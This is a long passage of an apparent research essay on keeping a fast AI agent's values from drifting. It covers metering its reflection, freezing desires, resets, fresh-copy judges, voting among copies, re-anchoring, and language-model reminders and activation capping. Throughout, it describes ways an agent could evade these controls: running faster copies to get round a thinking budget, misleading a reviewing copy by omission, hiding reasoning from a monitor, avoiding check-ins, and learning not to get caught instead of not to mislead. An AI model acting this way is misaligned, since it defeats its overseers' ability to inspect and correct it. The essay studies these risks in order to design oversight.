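The triggers work best together. Reviewers could pause the Monday agent after a random interval of one to three subjective years, or earlier if it had learned an unusual amount or was about to start on a subject from a list they had drawn up. They could still book a longer examination with outside experts on a fixed date. The list should be short, because reviewers who have to check the agent fifty times a week will probably start approving it without looking.

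## Limiting reflection and learning between check-ins

If overseers can't check a fast agent often enough, they can try metering, which means limiting how much the agent thinks, learns or reflects before the next check-in. They could meter the agent's running time, the length of each piece of thinking, the changes to its desires, or the subjects it thinks about. Nobody has tried any of this on a brain-like AGI, so the support for each method comes from argument and from comparisons with people and language models.

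### Slowing or pausing the agent

The simplest budget limits subjective time. In the invented example with random drift, the best interval between checks was two subjective years. Weekly checks would match that interval if the Monday agent ran at 104 times human speed instead of 520. Its operators could also run it at full speed for 1.4 days and then pause it until the next check-in.

Slowing the agent and pausing it both give it two years of experience, but slowing shortens its waits for people. At the lower speed, a colleague who takes a minute to reply keeps it waiting for less than two subjective hours instead of nearly nine. If people talked to it for an hour a day, it would spend about three subjective months alone between conversations instead of 16. Slowing therefore seems better for an agent whose values depend on human contact, while pausing suits work that arrives in bursts.

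How much these limits slow the work depends on how much of it is thinking. The table compares a job that would take a person ten years of pure thought with the earlier example of 36 hours of thinking and 4 hours of waiting for an experiment.

| Speed-up factor | Experience in a week | Time for the ten-year job | Time for the job with an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 10 years | 1 week | 4 hours 4 minutes |
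| 104 | 2 years | 5 weeks | 4 hours 21 minutes |
| 52 | 1 year | 10 weeks | 4 hours 42 minutes |
| 10 | 10 weeks | 1 year | 7 hours 36 minutes |

Slowing the agent from 520 to 104 times human speed makes the first job take five times as long, but the second only about 7% longer. For the second kind of job, a better option could be to keep the agent at full speed and suspend it during each experiment. It would finish about 41 such jobs in a week, working on one at a time, and gain about two months of experience instead of ten years. This would reduce the agent's output only if it could have worked on another job while waiting.

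In AI 2027's computing forecast, the same chips produce far more in total when they run many slow copies of an agent instead of a few fast ones. A company whose work divides easily among isolated copies might therefore gain commercially from running them slowly.

A slowed agent could get around its budget by handing its thinking to something faster. For example, it could rent computers, run a copy of itself at full speed and read the copy's conclusions. Its meter would then show two years, even though ten years of reflection had influenced it. The operators would therefore have to count the time of every copy and helper whose results the agent used. They would also need to leave the agent enough time to finish safely, because stopping halfway through updating patients' prescriptions could do harm. Even with these measures, the agent's values could still drift within the two years, for example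 after it read an unsettling philosophy book.

### Dividing a question among short deliberations

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed schemes in which no person or AI thinks for long. A worker has perhaps an hour to answer a question and can pass smaller questions to helpers, who also have an hour each and can pass on smaller questions of their own.

Suppose a group of hospitals is deciding whether to close a small maternity ward. The first worker might ask helpers how many babies are born there, how long an ambulance takes to reach the next ward, and whether that ward has enough midwives. The helper with the ambulance question might ask others about distances and traffic, then combine their answers.

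If every worker passes on ten questions, six layers contain 111,111 workers, who together do more than twelve years of thinking. Each worker thinks for an hour, which takes about seven seconds of real time at the Monday agent's speed. All of them can start from the state the reviewers approved, and none has time to change much.

This works only for problems that divide into small pieces. Programmers tried something similar in late 2018, each spending ten minutes on a problem before passing the code to someone who had never seen it. They solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

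The hardest exercise in an advanced textbook would be a worse case. Someone who studied the book for months might see which method would work. A worker with an hour couldn't learn the concepts, and without them wouldn't know which smaller questions to ask. Overseers could allow each worker a month instead, but that would restore some of the time in which values can change.

Dividing a task can also lose knowledge that nobody can put into words. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai compares the problem to translation. A translator may notice that a sentence sounds wrong without knowing any rule it breaks, but helpers who each looked up one word would miss this. Christiano's approach depends on the workers having a notion of what it means to help users and keep them in control. Wei Dai suggests that the details of this notion may be stored like a translator's skill, deep in a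 neural network's connections. If so, a worker who sees only a fragment of a problem may not recognise that the notion applies.

A group of workers might act badly even if every worker has good values. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in a reply to Christiano published by MIRI, an AI safety research institute, by drawing on an argument from the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined an English speaker who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, and argued that nothing in the arrangement understands Chinese because the person doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to infer that a whole system lacks something because its parts lack it, and that it is no safer to infer that a system is aligned because its parts are. The second inference would need further assumptions about how the parts fit together.

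The hospital agent's letter to the grieving daughter shows how this could happen. One worker summarises the father's last days in a sentence and leaves out his pain to save space. Another, who sees only the summary, writes that he died peacefully. A third checks that the letter is kind. Nobody has lied, but the daughter receives a false letter. A fourth worker who compared the letter with the medical records would catch the error, but someone has to realise the check is needed.

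### Stopping changes to desires

Overseers who need an agent to think for long stretches could let its beliefs change but not its desires. A brain-like AGI would update the two by separate processes, so its operators could in principle switch off desire updates by setting the learning rate for that process to zero. The agent that valued reusing old code at 0.65 would keep valuing it at 0.65, however many more programs passed their tests. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes rules out switching off belief updates, because an AGI has to keep learning how the world works to get anything important done.

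Today's language models go further than this, since their weights don't change at all while people use them. Transformer describes this as good for now, because malicious users could easily persuade a model to be racist if it updated every time it received feedback.

Byrnes uses "sculpting" to mean the way desire updating shapes an agent's desires to fit its reward function. Too much sculpting leads the agent to exploit the function's loopholes. Byrnes warns that if the reward function includes positive feedback from people, an AGI might learn to get that feedback by kidnapping their families.

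Too little sculpting leaves old desires attached to concepts that have since changed. Suppose the hospital agent wants to follow patients' wishes, by which it means what patients have said or signed, and operators freeze its desires at that point. The hospitals then buy software that predicts what unconscious patients would want. As the agent learns to rely on these predictions, it starts to count them as wishes too, so its unchanged desire now leads it to follow the software's predictions.

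Freezing also makes an agent's desires depend on what it happened to learn beforehand. Byrnes calls this the minor danger of under-sculpting, since it still seems possible to guess roughly what will happen. But an agent whose desires fully match its reward function is at least easier to reason about, because programmers can look at the function and ask which strategies would score highly.

Stopping at the right moment would let operators avoid both dangers only if the agent formed the right desires before the wrong ones. Programmers often stop training a model early because it tends to learn the broad pattern in the data first and the accidental details later. Byrnes doubts that desires form in such a convenient order. An AGI might learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because getting caught immediately and visibly annoys the other person. If so, stopping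 early would only preserve the wrong desire.

A commenter on the post thinks an AGI would be more likely to mislead people as a means to other goals than for its own sake. Byrnes replies that either could happen, just as someone may avoid stubbing a toe because it would ruin their chances in a marathon or simply because it hurts. In the commenter's scenario, freezing an agent's desires might not make it safe, because it can discover that lying works by updating only its beliefs.

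One agent can also have both problems. The same commenter points out that an AGI might exploit its reward function in one area and cling to an outdated concept in another, so the terms "under" and "over" misleadingly suggest a happy medium. A single setting for the whole agent couldn't fix both.

Freezing desires would probably also make an agent less capable. People learn to like what usually works, so they don't work out the consequences of everything they do. An agent that couldn't learn to like new things would have to work out that it should use the archive before every programming job. Byrnes thinks this loss may be modest, since planning doesn't require updating desires. He also thinks developers could allow new desires but keep them too weak to override the important ones.

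Capping the strength of new desires would reduce dilution. In the earlier example, ninety new desires reduced honesty's share of the total from 10% to 1%. If each were capped at a hundredth of honesty's strength, honesty's share would fall only to about 9.2%.

Byrnes proposed a stronger version of this in 2023. Developers would find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside an AGI, turn it into a very strong desire, and keep that desire from fading and other desires from rivalling it. He has since become more pessimistic, because the concept would keep changing. Some researchers hope to find a concept so precise that no discovery could change its meaning. According to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, such a concept would also have to be safe for a powerful AGI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful enough to help society withstand dangerous AGIs. Byrnes knows of no concept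 that meets all these conditions. The concept of a diamond, for example, is fairly precise, but an AGI that wanted only diamonds would be neither safe nor much help.

### Updating only when people are present

Developers could block updates to desires only of certain kinds or in certain situations, instead of freezing every desire. Byrnes's main example is human compassion, which he says mostly stops updating when other people are absent.

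To show what needs explaining, Byrnes imagines that Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a series of buttons. He would press the first, which puts a speck of dust in the eye of an unreachably distant alien and prevents 100,000 people from catching HIV. The offers get worse each day, and by the tenth day the button destroys a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in return for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse that offer, even though nobody would ever find out. An AGI that lost reward only when caught would have learned from each unpunished press to accept the next offer.

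Byrnes explains the difference partly by how the brain learns to recognise other people. The brainstem has built-in detectors for faces, voices and human touch. While they are responding, another part of the brain learns what else goes with a person's presence. Its learning rate otherwise drops to zero, but it still reacts to what it has learned to recognise, including the thought of someone suffering. The thought of the aliens is therefore unpleasant in itself, and profiting from their absence doesn't teach the brain to stop minding. This is Byrnes's hypothesis, and he describes his account as simplified.

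Another commenter expects at least 1% to 5% of people to keep pressing the buttons, and attributes much of people's good behaviour to their need for each other and the risk of getting caught. Byrnes agrees, and says he means only to show that such compassion is possible. A third commenter notes that for most of history, hardly anyone objected to slavery, even people who saw slaves suffer every day, so being near someone evidently isn't enough to make people learn compassion for them.

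Reviewers could try something similar with the Monday agent by letting its feelings about honesty change only during a daily hour of conversation with people, at human speed. Those feelings would then have seven hours a week to change instead of ten subjective years, less than 1/12,000 of the time. This would largely undo the effect of the agent's speed on that kind of drift, and reviewers could observe all seven hours. But the agent's beliefs would still have ten subjective years to change by Monday, so its feelings about honesty might no longer fit them.

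Talking to the wrong people, or getting the wrong reactions, such as thanks for comforting lies, could also do a lot of damage in those seven hours. The agent might even find ways to make its overseers react as it wished. The operators would therefore have to choose carefully who talked to it and verify that those people were real.

Selective updating can also preserve a mistaken reaction. Byrnes gives the example of someone whose fear of spiders is set off just by thinking of one, and whose brain then treats the fear as evidence that spiders are dangerous. The person may meet thousands of harmless spiders without getting over the fear, and may need carefully designed exposure therapy. An agent that learned to feel anxious whenever it disagreed with a doctor might also stay that way, so reviewers would need a way to let a reaction change again after they had closed it to updating.

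### Restricting what the agent thinks about

Overseers could also keep the agent away from subjects that are likely to change its values. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution worried about drift could decline to investigate technologies and philosophical ideas it didn't need. If a particular argument kept causing problems, weak AI systems could learn to recognise it and keep it from reaching other AI systems. At the extreme, the institution could forbid all reasoning that might plausibly shift values, which would halt philosophy. It could even stop technological progress so that it never faced a dilemma it hadn't considered in advance, though it might then be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

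A less extreme institution would want to ban only reflection on values. *AGI and Lock-in* gives this some support by arguing that purely technological progress isn't very likely to cause drift. That seems right for a better battery, but some inventions raise moral questions as soon as people use them. Ventilators, for example, made doctors reconsider what counts as death.

Suppose the Monday agent has to find a faster way to test epilepsy drugs. It discovers that lab-grown brain tissue predicts patients' reactions well, and that larger, more complex pieces predict them better. Eventually, the tissue responds to damage somewhat like an injured brain. To choose a test method, the agent now has to ask whether the tissue can suffer. If its overseers have forbidden it to consider that question, it will either abandon the best method or carry on as if the answer were no.

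The agent could pass the question to people. A reply that took a day would keep it waiting for about 17 subjective months, so the operators should suspend it or give it other work. They could also ask a fresh copy to consider the question for an hour and return a ruling without the arguments. The main agent would then know what it was allowed to do without having thought much about why. But the ruling would be only as good as an hour's thought allows, and the agent might still wonder why it was made.

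*AGI and Lock-in* describes a related way to organise research. First, experiments would find the smallest change to a trusted system that gave it the necessary skill. The resulting researchers could then think about their subject for as long as they needed, but copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve every insight or design. In the epilepsy project, a copy might approve twenty improvements to the tissue and reject the twenty-first because of the new response to damage. But it could miss the problem if each improvement looked harmless and it knew too little about brains.

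Training an agent not to think about its own goals might be harder than keeping it away from outside subjects. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, considers this for future agents based on language models. He imagines an agent sorting product reviews. To do this well, it has to ask why it is sorting them, and it finds that a user wants to know whether a product is good. The agent might then ask why it does what users want. Developers would have to encourage the first question and discourage the second, although both use the same skill.

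Herd thinks careful training might manage this, but probably not thoroughly enough to keep the second question from ever coming up. As an agent learned during training to ask that question less often, there would be fewer chances to strengthen its resistance, which might end up barely adequate for the situations it had met. He compares the gap in the agent's understanding to "a dike that's fated to burst", because the abilities that let it understand people and complicated software would also help it notice the gap. He hopes this intuition is wrong, or that the gap would last long enough to be useful.

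A separate monitor could summarise what the agent was thinking about and stop it from dwelling on its own goals. But if the Monday agent started such a thought once every subjective day and the monitor stopped 999 out of 1,000, three or four would still get through each week. Herd warns that one might be enough if the agent could remember its conclusion. A capable agent might also notice the monitor and learn to hide its reasoning.

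Developers could instead provoke these thoughts during training, while people are watching. Herd proposes this mainly as a way to train many of the thoughts away, but the idea also suggests an alternative to banning reflection. Reviewers could have the agent reflect only at check-ins, where they could slow it down, ask what it thinks its goals are, and follow its reasoning. They would learn something that a successful ban would have hidden, although the agent's values might change during the conversation.

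### When the agent avoids experiences by choice

An agent may limit its own changes without any rule from its overseers. Byrnes avoids cigarettes, which is an example of what he calls "deliberate incomplete exploration", in which an agent stays away from situations that it expects would give it new desires. People sometimes go further and change how rewarding an experience would be. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes mentions alcoholics who take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and opioid addicts who take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. He describes this as editing their reward functions to agree with what they already want.

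Reviewers could use this by asking the agent at each check-in which experiences it wants to avoid before the next one. The hospital agent might ask not to see thank-you letters, because it has noticed that praise makes it less candid. It may know such things about itself better than its reviewers do. But it can avoid only the dangers it foresees, and people, at least, tend to underestimate how much they will change.

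Avoidance also protects bad desires as effectively as good ones. If the agent enjoyed deceiving people, it might avoid honest conversations for the same reason Byrnes avoids cigarettes. It might even try to avoid check-ins, because reviewers could change what it wants. Reviewers should therefore decide for themselves which requests to grant, and should be suspicious if the agent asks to avoid anything that could correct it.

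### Losing to faster competitors

A developer that limits its agent may lose to one that doesn't. Byrnes raised this worry about developers who keep pausing an AGI to examine it, but it applies to other limits too.

How far a careful firm falls behind depends on its methods and its business. If it slowed its agent from 520 to 104 times human speed, a rival that stayed at 520 would do five times as much thinking, which could decide a race to write software. In drug development, where experiments take most of the time, the same slowdown might barely matter. Some limits could save money. Herd points out that developers already have a reason to stop an agent from wasting computing power on thoughts that don't help with its task. But he expects that developers who are racing each other will cut costs and make mistakes when they build such safeguards.

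*AGI and Lock-in* avoids this problem by assuming an institution with no serious rivals. Such an institution could use very inefficient precautions because it could stop anyone else from using less trustworthy systems. Ordinary companies can't do that, so they would need an agreement with their competitors or a law that applied to all of them. A speed limit would probably be easier to enforce than a limit on reflection, because an inspector can time an agent without needing to know what it is thinking about.

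## Saving values and restoring them

If a check-in reveals that the Monday agent has drifted, its overseers will want to restore the values they approved. Operators can save the agent before the week begins and load the saved version afterwards, but loading it erases ten years of learning. Methods that keep more of the learning are also more likely to keep some of the drift.

### What a snapshot can contain

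A snapshot can hold the agent's complete state, a written statement of its values, or a set of its judgements on particular cases.

A complete state includes everything the agent needs to carry on from that moment, such as its weights, notes, reward function and the settings of its learning processes. Operators can restart it later and question it as they could have on the day they saved it, including about problems that have arisen since. A written statement is short enough for people to read and argue about, but it leaves out most of what the agent would have thought. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the Bible as an example. Writing gave the Bible's authors far more influence over later centuries than people had before writing, but nobody can now determine what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technology has created.

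A set of judgements falls between the two. Before its first week, the hospital agent might rule on 2,000 difficult letters and give its reasons. Reviewers could later show it the same letters and count how many rulings had changed. But for a new kind of letter, they would have to guess from the most similar old one.

Storing any of these accurately is the easy part. If each stored bit has a 1% chance of damage, keeping three copies and using the majority value reduces the chance of an error to about 0.03%, and keeping five reduces it to about 0.001%. This works only if damage to each copy is independent, so operators would keep the copies in different places, because a single disaster could destroy every copy in one data centre.

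Even a perfect record doesn't settle how the saved values apply to new facts. The hospitals can change while the saved hospital agent stays the same every Monday. Suppose they buy software that imitates dead patients' voices, and a daughter asks whether she should talk to "her father". She knows it is software, so a rule against creating false beliefs doesn't forbid it, and the 2,000 letters contain nothing similar. The reviewers could start up the saved agent and ask it, but they would first have to explain the software, and the answer might depend on whether they called it a memorial or an impersonation.

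Overseers could use a snapshot in at least four ways:

| Use | What remains of the ten years' learning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | Nothing, except any notes the operators keep | The same drift can happen again |
| Fresh copy as judge | All of it, in the experienced agent | The judge depends on its briefing |
| Vote among copies | All of it, divided among the copies | The copies may drift together |
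| Re-anchoring | Most facts and skills | Values may not be separable from the rest of the mind |

### Starting again from a tested state

Shulman thought short-lived copies of a saved emulation would be more productive, as well as having trusted motives. People work much better at some times than at others, so an employer could save an emulation at its best and use a fresh copy for each short task. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. *AGI and Lock-in* says frequent resets also make testing easier, because testers can concentrate on the short stretches of experience an agent could have before its next reset.

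If operators reset the Monday agent every hour, it would never have more than about three subjective weeks to drift from its tested state. If they reset it only on Mondays, it could drift for ten subjective years each week, but the drift wouldn't carry over into the next week.

A reset doesn't remove the cause of the drift. If thank-you letters led the agent to like comforting lies last week, they may have the same effect on the restored agent this week. The reviewers could test this by withholding the letters from the restored agent and seeing whether it still came to like the lies.

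The restored agent would also know nothing its predecessor had learned. Letting it read its predecessor's notes would save time, but notes can pass on drift. GPT-4o mini's trading record passed drift on to some newer models.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a 2011 reply to Shulman, Hanson argued that relying on brief copies of one central mind could greatly reduce innovation. The copies would adapt to different tasks, and there might be no easy way to merge them into a single mind with all their adaptations. Keeping only the best all-rounder would not be enough, because it might be much worse at each task than the specialist.

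Suppose three copies of the hospital agent spend a week working, one on cancer care, one on transplants and one on legal complaints. By the next Monday, each has ten years of experience in its field. If the operators keep only the cancer specialist, they lose ten years of learning about transplants and ten about legal complaints.

Byrnes's idea that cloned AGIs could merge their weight updates offers a partial answer. It would probably work best if the copies merged often, before they diverged much, but merging would also spread any drift. Hanson accepted that all the workers doing a certain range of tasks might be copies of one intensively trained em. The hospitals could therefore keep a tested snapshot for each specialty. The reviewers would have to approve several agents instead of one, and check each again whenever they wanted to save what it had learned.

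Hanson suspected that Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that would take little effort to copy into every part of a large mind. If that were right, operators could keep all three specialists and paste the old file back into each. Hanson thought it far from obvious that values could be separated from the rest of a mind so easily. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort.

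### A fresh copy with the final say

Overseers who can't repair an experienced agent's values could let it keep working but take away its authority over important decisions. It would submit each one to a fresh copy of the approved agent, which would review the case, decide and then shut down. The experienced agent would keep everything it had learned, and drift could not build up in the copies making the decisions.

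This needn't add much thinking time. If the Monday agent made one important decision every subjective day, the judges would hear roughly 3,650 cases a week. That would add about 4% to the agent's ten years of thinking at one hour per case, or a third at eight hours per case.

The briefings would probably get longer as the week went on, because the agent would have read and worked out more that the judge didn't know. The agent is best placed to write them, but the judge is there to check the agent's judgement. A drifted agent could mislead the judge without lying, by leaving out whatever no longer seemed important to it. In the case of the grieving daughter, it might describe her distress but omit her request for the truth.

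The judge should therefore see her letter and her father's medical records, and be able to ask its own questions. A second fresh copy could also write a rival briefing from the same records. If two judges with different briefings disagreed, the case could go to people.

A judge that required reasons would also overrule anything the agent had learned but couldn't put into words, such as a sense that a family wasn't ready for the details of a death. The judge could instead block only replies it was confident were wrong, but it would then miss subtler drift.

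Whatever changed the agent could also affect the judges. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that if even a few judges suspected this, they could raise the alarm and have the agent and all the judges reset. If a bad argument had a 90% chance of persuading each of twenty judges, independently, there would still be an 88% chance that at least one would remain unpersuaded. But if a single objection is enough for a reset, false alarms become a problem. If each judge independently objected to 2% of harmless decisions, about a third of harmless decisions would cause a reset.

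### A vote among copies

Operators could also start five copies from the approved snapshot, give them slightly different experiences, and act on the majority's decision. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least three are wrong is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

The majority is therefore wrong about 0.9% of the time. But copies of one agent, like AI reviewers built from one model, will probably share some mistakes. Suppose that in 5% of cases a shared cause misleads all five, and that the rest of each copy's 10% error rate is independent. The majority is then wrong about 5.1% of the time, and adding more copies cannot bring that below 5%.

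Voting can even make steady drift worse. In the earlier random-walk example, a single agent had a 34% chance of being out of bounds after ten subjective years. If five copies drifted independently, the chance that at least three were out of bounds on the same side would be about 8%. With steady drift added, a single agent had about a 99% chance of being out of bounds, and the chance for a majority of five copies would be more than 99.99%. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps against drift caused by chance experiences but not against drift caused by a loophole in the copies' reward function.

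A unanimous vote by copies of the same agent should therefore provide little reassurance. Reviewers would learn more if some voters had different training or reward functions.

### Fixing a chosen desire in place

Re-anchoring moves an agent's values back towards a reference while keeping what it has learned. The closest proposal for a brain-like AGI is Byrnes's 2023 plan to make "human flourishing" a lasting, dominant desire. He called the plan mediocre and said he didn't know whether it would lead to a good future.

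To explain how it would work, Byrnes asks readers to imagine that the person they most admire says they love the moon, and that this makes the readers love it too. The readers might start collecting moon-themed trading cards, and they would certainly oppose a villain who planned to blow up the moon. Nobody has to teach them these preferences one by one. In Byrnes's account, the brain attaches a good or bad feeling to a concept, and thoughts that include the concept take on some of that feeling.

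Developers who wanted an AGI to desire human flourishing would first have to find that concept in its network. They could show the AGI videos and record which parts of the network became active when someone said "human flourishing". They would then have to check that they had found the concept itself, and not the idea of a person saying those words. After that, they would edit the AGI so that it strongly desired what the concept referred to.

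Another option is to set all the AGI's other desires to zero, but then it would have to work out why it should recharge its battery. Byrnes suggests letting the old desires fade gradually while the AGI learns to value whatever serves the new one. He expects a desire learned this way to stay weaker than the desire it serves, though he admits the AGI might still put the learned desire first.

Reviewers could adapt this plan for every check-in. Suppose the Monday agent starts with a desire for honesty at strength 1 and a desire for thanks at strength 0.1. A week later, the desire for thanks has grown to 1.5. The reviewers could set it back to 0.1, and the agent would still know everything it had learned about grief. They would have to choose which changes to reverse, though, because the agent might also have come to like checking doses twice, which they would want to keep.

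Finding the agent's desire for honesty could be especially hard. Byrnes explains that developers could find the concept "I am being helpful" only by catching an AGI being sincerely helpful, and they can't tell from its behaviour whether it is sincere. The same is true of "I am being honest". Timing is another problem. Byrnes hoped that developers could edit an AGI after it understood the chosen concept but before it was willing and able to stop them. Reviewers who re-anchored an agent every week would soon be editing one well past that stage.

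Restoring a desire's strength would also not reverse a shift in its meaning, the problem that made Byrnes more pessimistic. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he compares such a plan to building on "shifting sand". The reviewers would also have to restore the hospital agent's old idea of deception, which may be linked to much of what it has learned.

People disagree about how badly this would go wrong. Some expect an agent whose concepts had shifted to gradually start to misbehave or to make philosophical mistakes, which might give reviewers time to correct it. Byrnes leans towards expecting blatant failures, but says he has no crisp argument for this.

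### Reminders for language models

Researchers have also tested simpler ways of keeping language models to their goals, the simplest of which is to repeat the goal. In *Drift No More*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had three models play customers of a shop or an airline, each with a goal such as changing a flight. At every turn, they compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which was given the same goal and conversation. Their measure, KL divergence, is zero when two models give identical probabilities and rises as the probabilities diverge.

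The divergence stopped growing and fluctuated around a level that depended on the model. In another set of conversations, the researchers restated the goal at the fourth and seventh turns. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, this lowered the estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6 (about 14%). A separate AI judge also rated the models' replies 0.2 to 0.6 points higher on a five-point scale. The models sometimes began to drift again after the reminders.

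Dongre and colleagues estimated these levels by fitting a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

If b is negative, the divergence settles at −a/b. With invented values of 5.1 for a and −0.25 for b, it settles at 20.4, where the 5.1 added each turn equals the quarter of the divergence lost. Reminders that removed an average of 0.7 per turn would lower that level to 17.6. In this model, reminders reduce drift but don't eliminate it, and they help only while they continue.

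The fitted line is weak evidence that anything pulls a model back towards its goal. A lower reading tends to follow an unusually high one by chance alone, which also makes b negative. GPT-4.1 is also a different model from LLaMA, so some divergence would remain even if LLaMA never drifted from its goal.

Dongre and colleagues studied the loss of information from a conversation, which they distinguish from a change in values. A reminder may help an agent that has lost track of its instructions, but the hospital agent, six subjective years into its week, might remember the rule about honesty and disagree with it.

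### Holding a model in character

Researchers can also intervene in a model's internal activity. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied "persona drift", in which a model slips out of its usual character as a helpful assistant. They had three models answer 240 questions in the roles of up to 275 characters, including a consultant, a pirate and a ghost, and then answer the same questions as themselves. They subtracted the models' average internal activity in the roles from their average as themselves to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this direction indicates how much it is behaving like its usual self.

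The models stayed in character during coding and other well-defined tasks, but tended to drift out of it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the models' own workings. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. This is a concern for anyone who plans to have an agent write to grieving families all day.

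Lu and colleagues reduced the problem with "activation capping", which sets a minimum position along the axis. If h is the model's activity at some point, v is the direction of the axis (with length 1) and τ is the minimum, capping replaces h with:

h + max(0, τ − h·v) × v

Here h·v is the model's position along the axis. If the minimum is 4, capping moves a model at 2.5 up by 1.5 and leaves a model at 6 unchanged. Lu and colleagues report that capping made harmful or bizarre responses less common without reducing the models' abilities, and it made the Llama conversation less harmful.

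The minimum has to suit the circumstances. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), a follow-up study, explains that Lu and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile of their calibration samples, so a quarter of those samples fell below it. They found that capping worked best in layers 46 to 53 of Qwen3-32B. But the follow-up study found that minimums calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal position in another language were below the English minimum, capping would alter its behaviour even when nothing was wrong.

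Ten years of learning could disrupt the calibration more than a change of language does. The reviewers could recalibrate every Monday, but they would need examples of the agent behaving as they wanted, and a drifted agent might no longer provide any.

Capping also preserves the assistant's character, which is not quite the same as its values. Traits such as calm and conscientiousness are typical of that character, but a calm and conscientious assistant could still tell the daughter a comforting lie.

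Neither reminders nor capping changes the model's weights, so the model keeps what it has learned. If the drift were in the weights, as it could be in a brain-like AGI, these methods might hide it until somebody switched them off.

### Choosing what to restore

Overseers could restore an agent to its first snapshot or to the last version they approved, or they could update it to match what people want now. The choice matters little after a week but a lot after a year.

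Suppose the Monday agent drifts ten units in the same direction every week, and re-anchoring removes 90% of the gap between the agent and its reference. If the reference is the last approved version, one unit of drift remains each week and becomes part of the next reference. After a year, the agent is 52 units from where it started. If the reference is always the first snapshot, the gap left after re-anchoring never exceeds about 1.1 units.

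However, the first snapshot lacks any improvements the reviewers have approved since. In the third week, they may have agreed that the agent should ask relatives how much they want to know before it describes a death. Restoring the agent's original values every Monday would undo that change.

The last approved version would include the improvement, but it might also include drift that the reviewers missed. If each check has an independent 50% chance of detecting a particular change, half the time the last approved snapshot will already contain the change when the reviewers detect it. Going back five snapshots would give them about a 97% chance of reaching one without the change, but a full reset to it would erase fifty subjective years. It would be better to keep every snapshot, ask each one the question that exposed the drift, and restore the most recent one that gives an acceptable answer.

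People's current wishes may differ from those in any snapshot, for instance if a new law gives families access to medical records. But someone has to find out what people want and put it into words, and the agent may have influenced the answer. If it had sent thousands of families letters containing comforting lies, some families might have come to prefer such letters. Reviewers who relied on those families' answers would then re-anchor the agent to preferences that its own drift had helped create.

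*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it might be good for an institution to resist all changes except those from a few sources it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The reviewers could similarly keep the agent's first 2,000 rulings as the reference and let people amend them one at a time, recording a date and a reason for each change. The new practice of asking relatives what they want to know would become part of the reference, but unapproved changes would not.

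### Resetting a mind that may matter morally

Besides the practical objections raised so far, resets may also raise ethical ones. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that imposing frequent resets, or some kinds of testing, on human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might matter morally too. But what harms an AI could be very different from what harms a person, and it may be possible to design systems that resets don't harm.

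Shulman mentions that people who think survival depends on psychological similarity might see replacing an emulation with a copy from the night before as no worse than forgetting a night of carousing. This comparison suits hourly resets better than weekly ones. An hourly reset would erase about three weeks of the Monday agent's memories, while a weekly reset would erase ten years of them, and the agent would lose any projects and friendships it had begun in that time.

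Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that making an AI safe could easily wrong it if it has moral interests. They imagine Emma, an emulation based on the brain scans of thousands of people. The company that makes her erases her memory when she makes undesirable choices, and often when she behaves well too, to keep her from forming subversive plans. It also keeps returning her to earlier, more productive states. She does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just had a nap and is back from a nice vacation.

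Destruction and brainwashing are the most relevant here of the ten wrongs that Bradley and Saad describe. A full reset that deletes the experienced agent may wrongfully destroy someone, and a system of fresh judges could involve thousands of such deletions a week. Re-anchoring deletes nobody, but it deliberately changes what an agent wants by bypassing its reasoning, which Bradley and Saad would probably count as brainwashing.

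The obvious defence of erasing a drifted agent is that it may be dangerous. Bradley and Saad reply that Emma's makers can hardly plead self-defence when they created her knowing the danger. This seems right as a criticism of the makers, but it doesn't follow that the people now at risk should leave a dangerous agent running. They could protect themselves by pausing the agent and storing it, so safety gives them a strong reason to stop it but a much weaker one to erase it.

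Storage also raises problems. Bradley and Saad ask when a company should make backups and what would prevent it from eventually destroying them wrongfully. If the operators stored the experienced Monday agent every week and started again from the approved version, they would have 52 stored minds after a year and perhaps no plan to run any of them again.

The agent might agree to resets in advance. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson suggests that em copies could accept the terms of their lives, including when those lives would end, before they were created. Bradley and Saad doubt that consent could justify Emma's treatment. She can't have agreed to the training that made her willing to agree, and she can't give informed consent while her makers deceive her for safety tests. Her consent might also lapse as her mind changed. This last problem would be acute for the Monday agent, because the mind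 that consented would be ten years younger than the mind the operators were about to erase.

Such an agent may not have moral interests at all. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that Emma has interests comparable to a person's, and they argue that even 1% is enough to require a justification. Weekly resets would erase 520 years of the Monday agent's memories in a calendar year. If there is a 1% chance that those memories matter as much as a person's, the expected loss is equivalent to about five years of a human life. A brain-like AGI would be less similar to a person than Emma is, so the right probability might be lower. But Bradley and Saad extend their argument to advanced successors of today's AI systems, which wouldn't be copies of human brains either.

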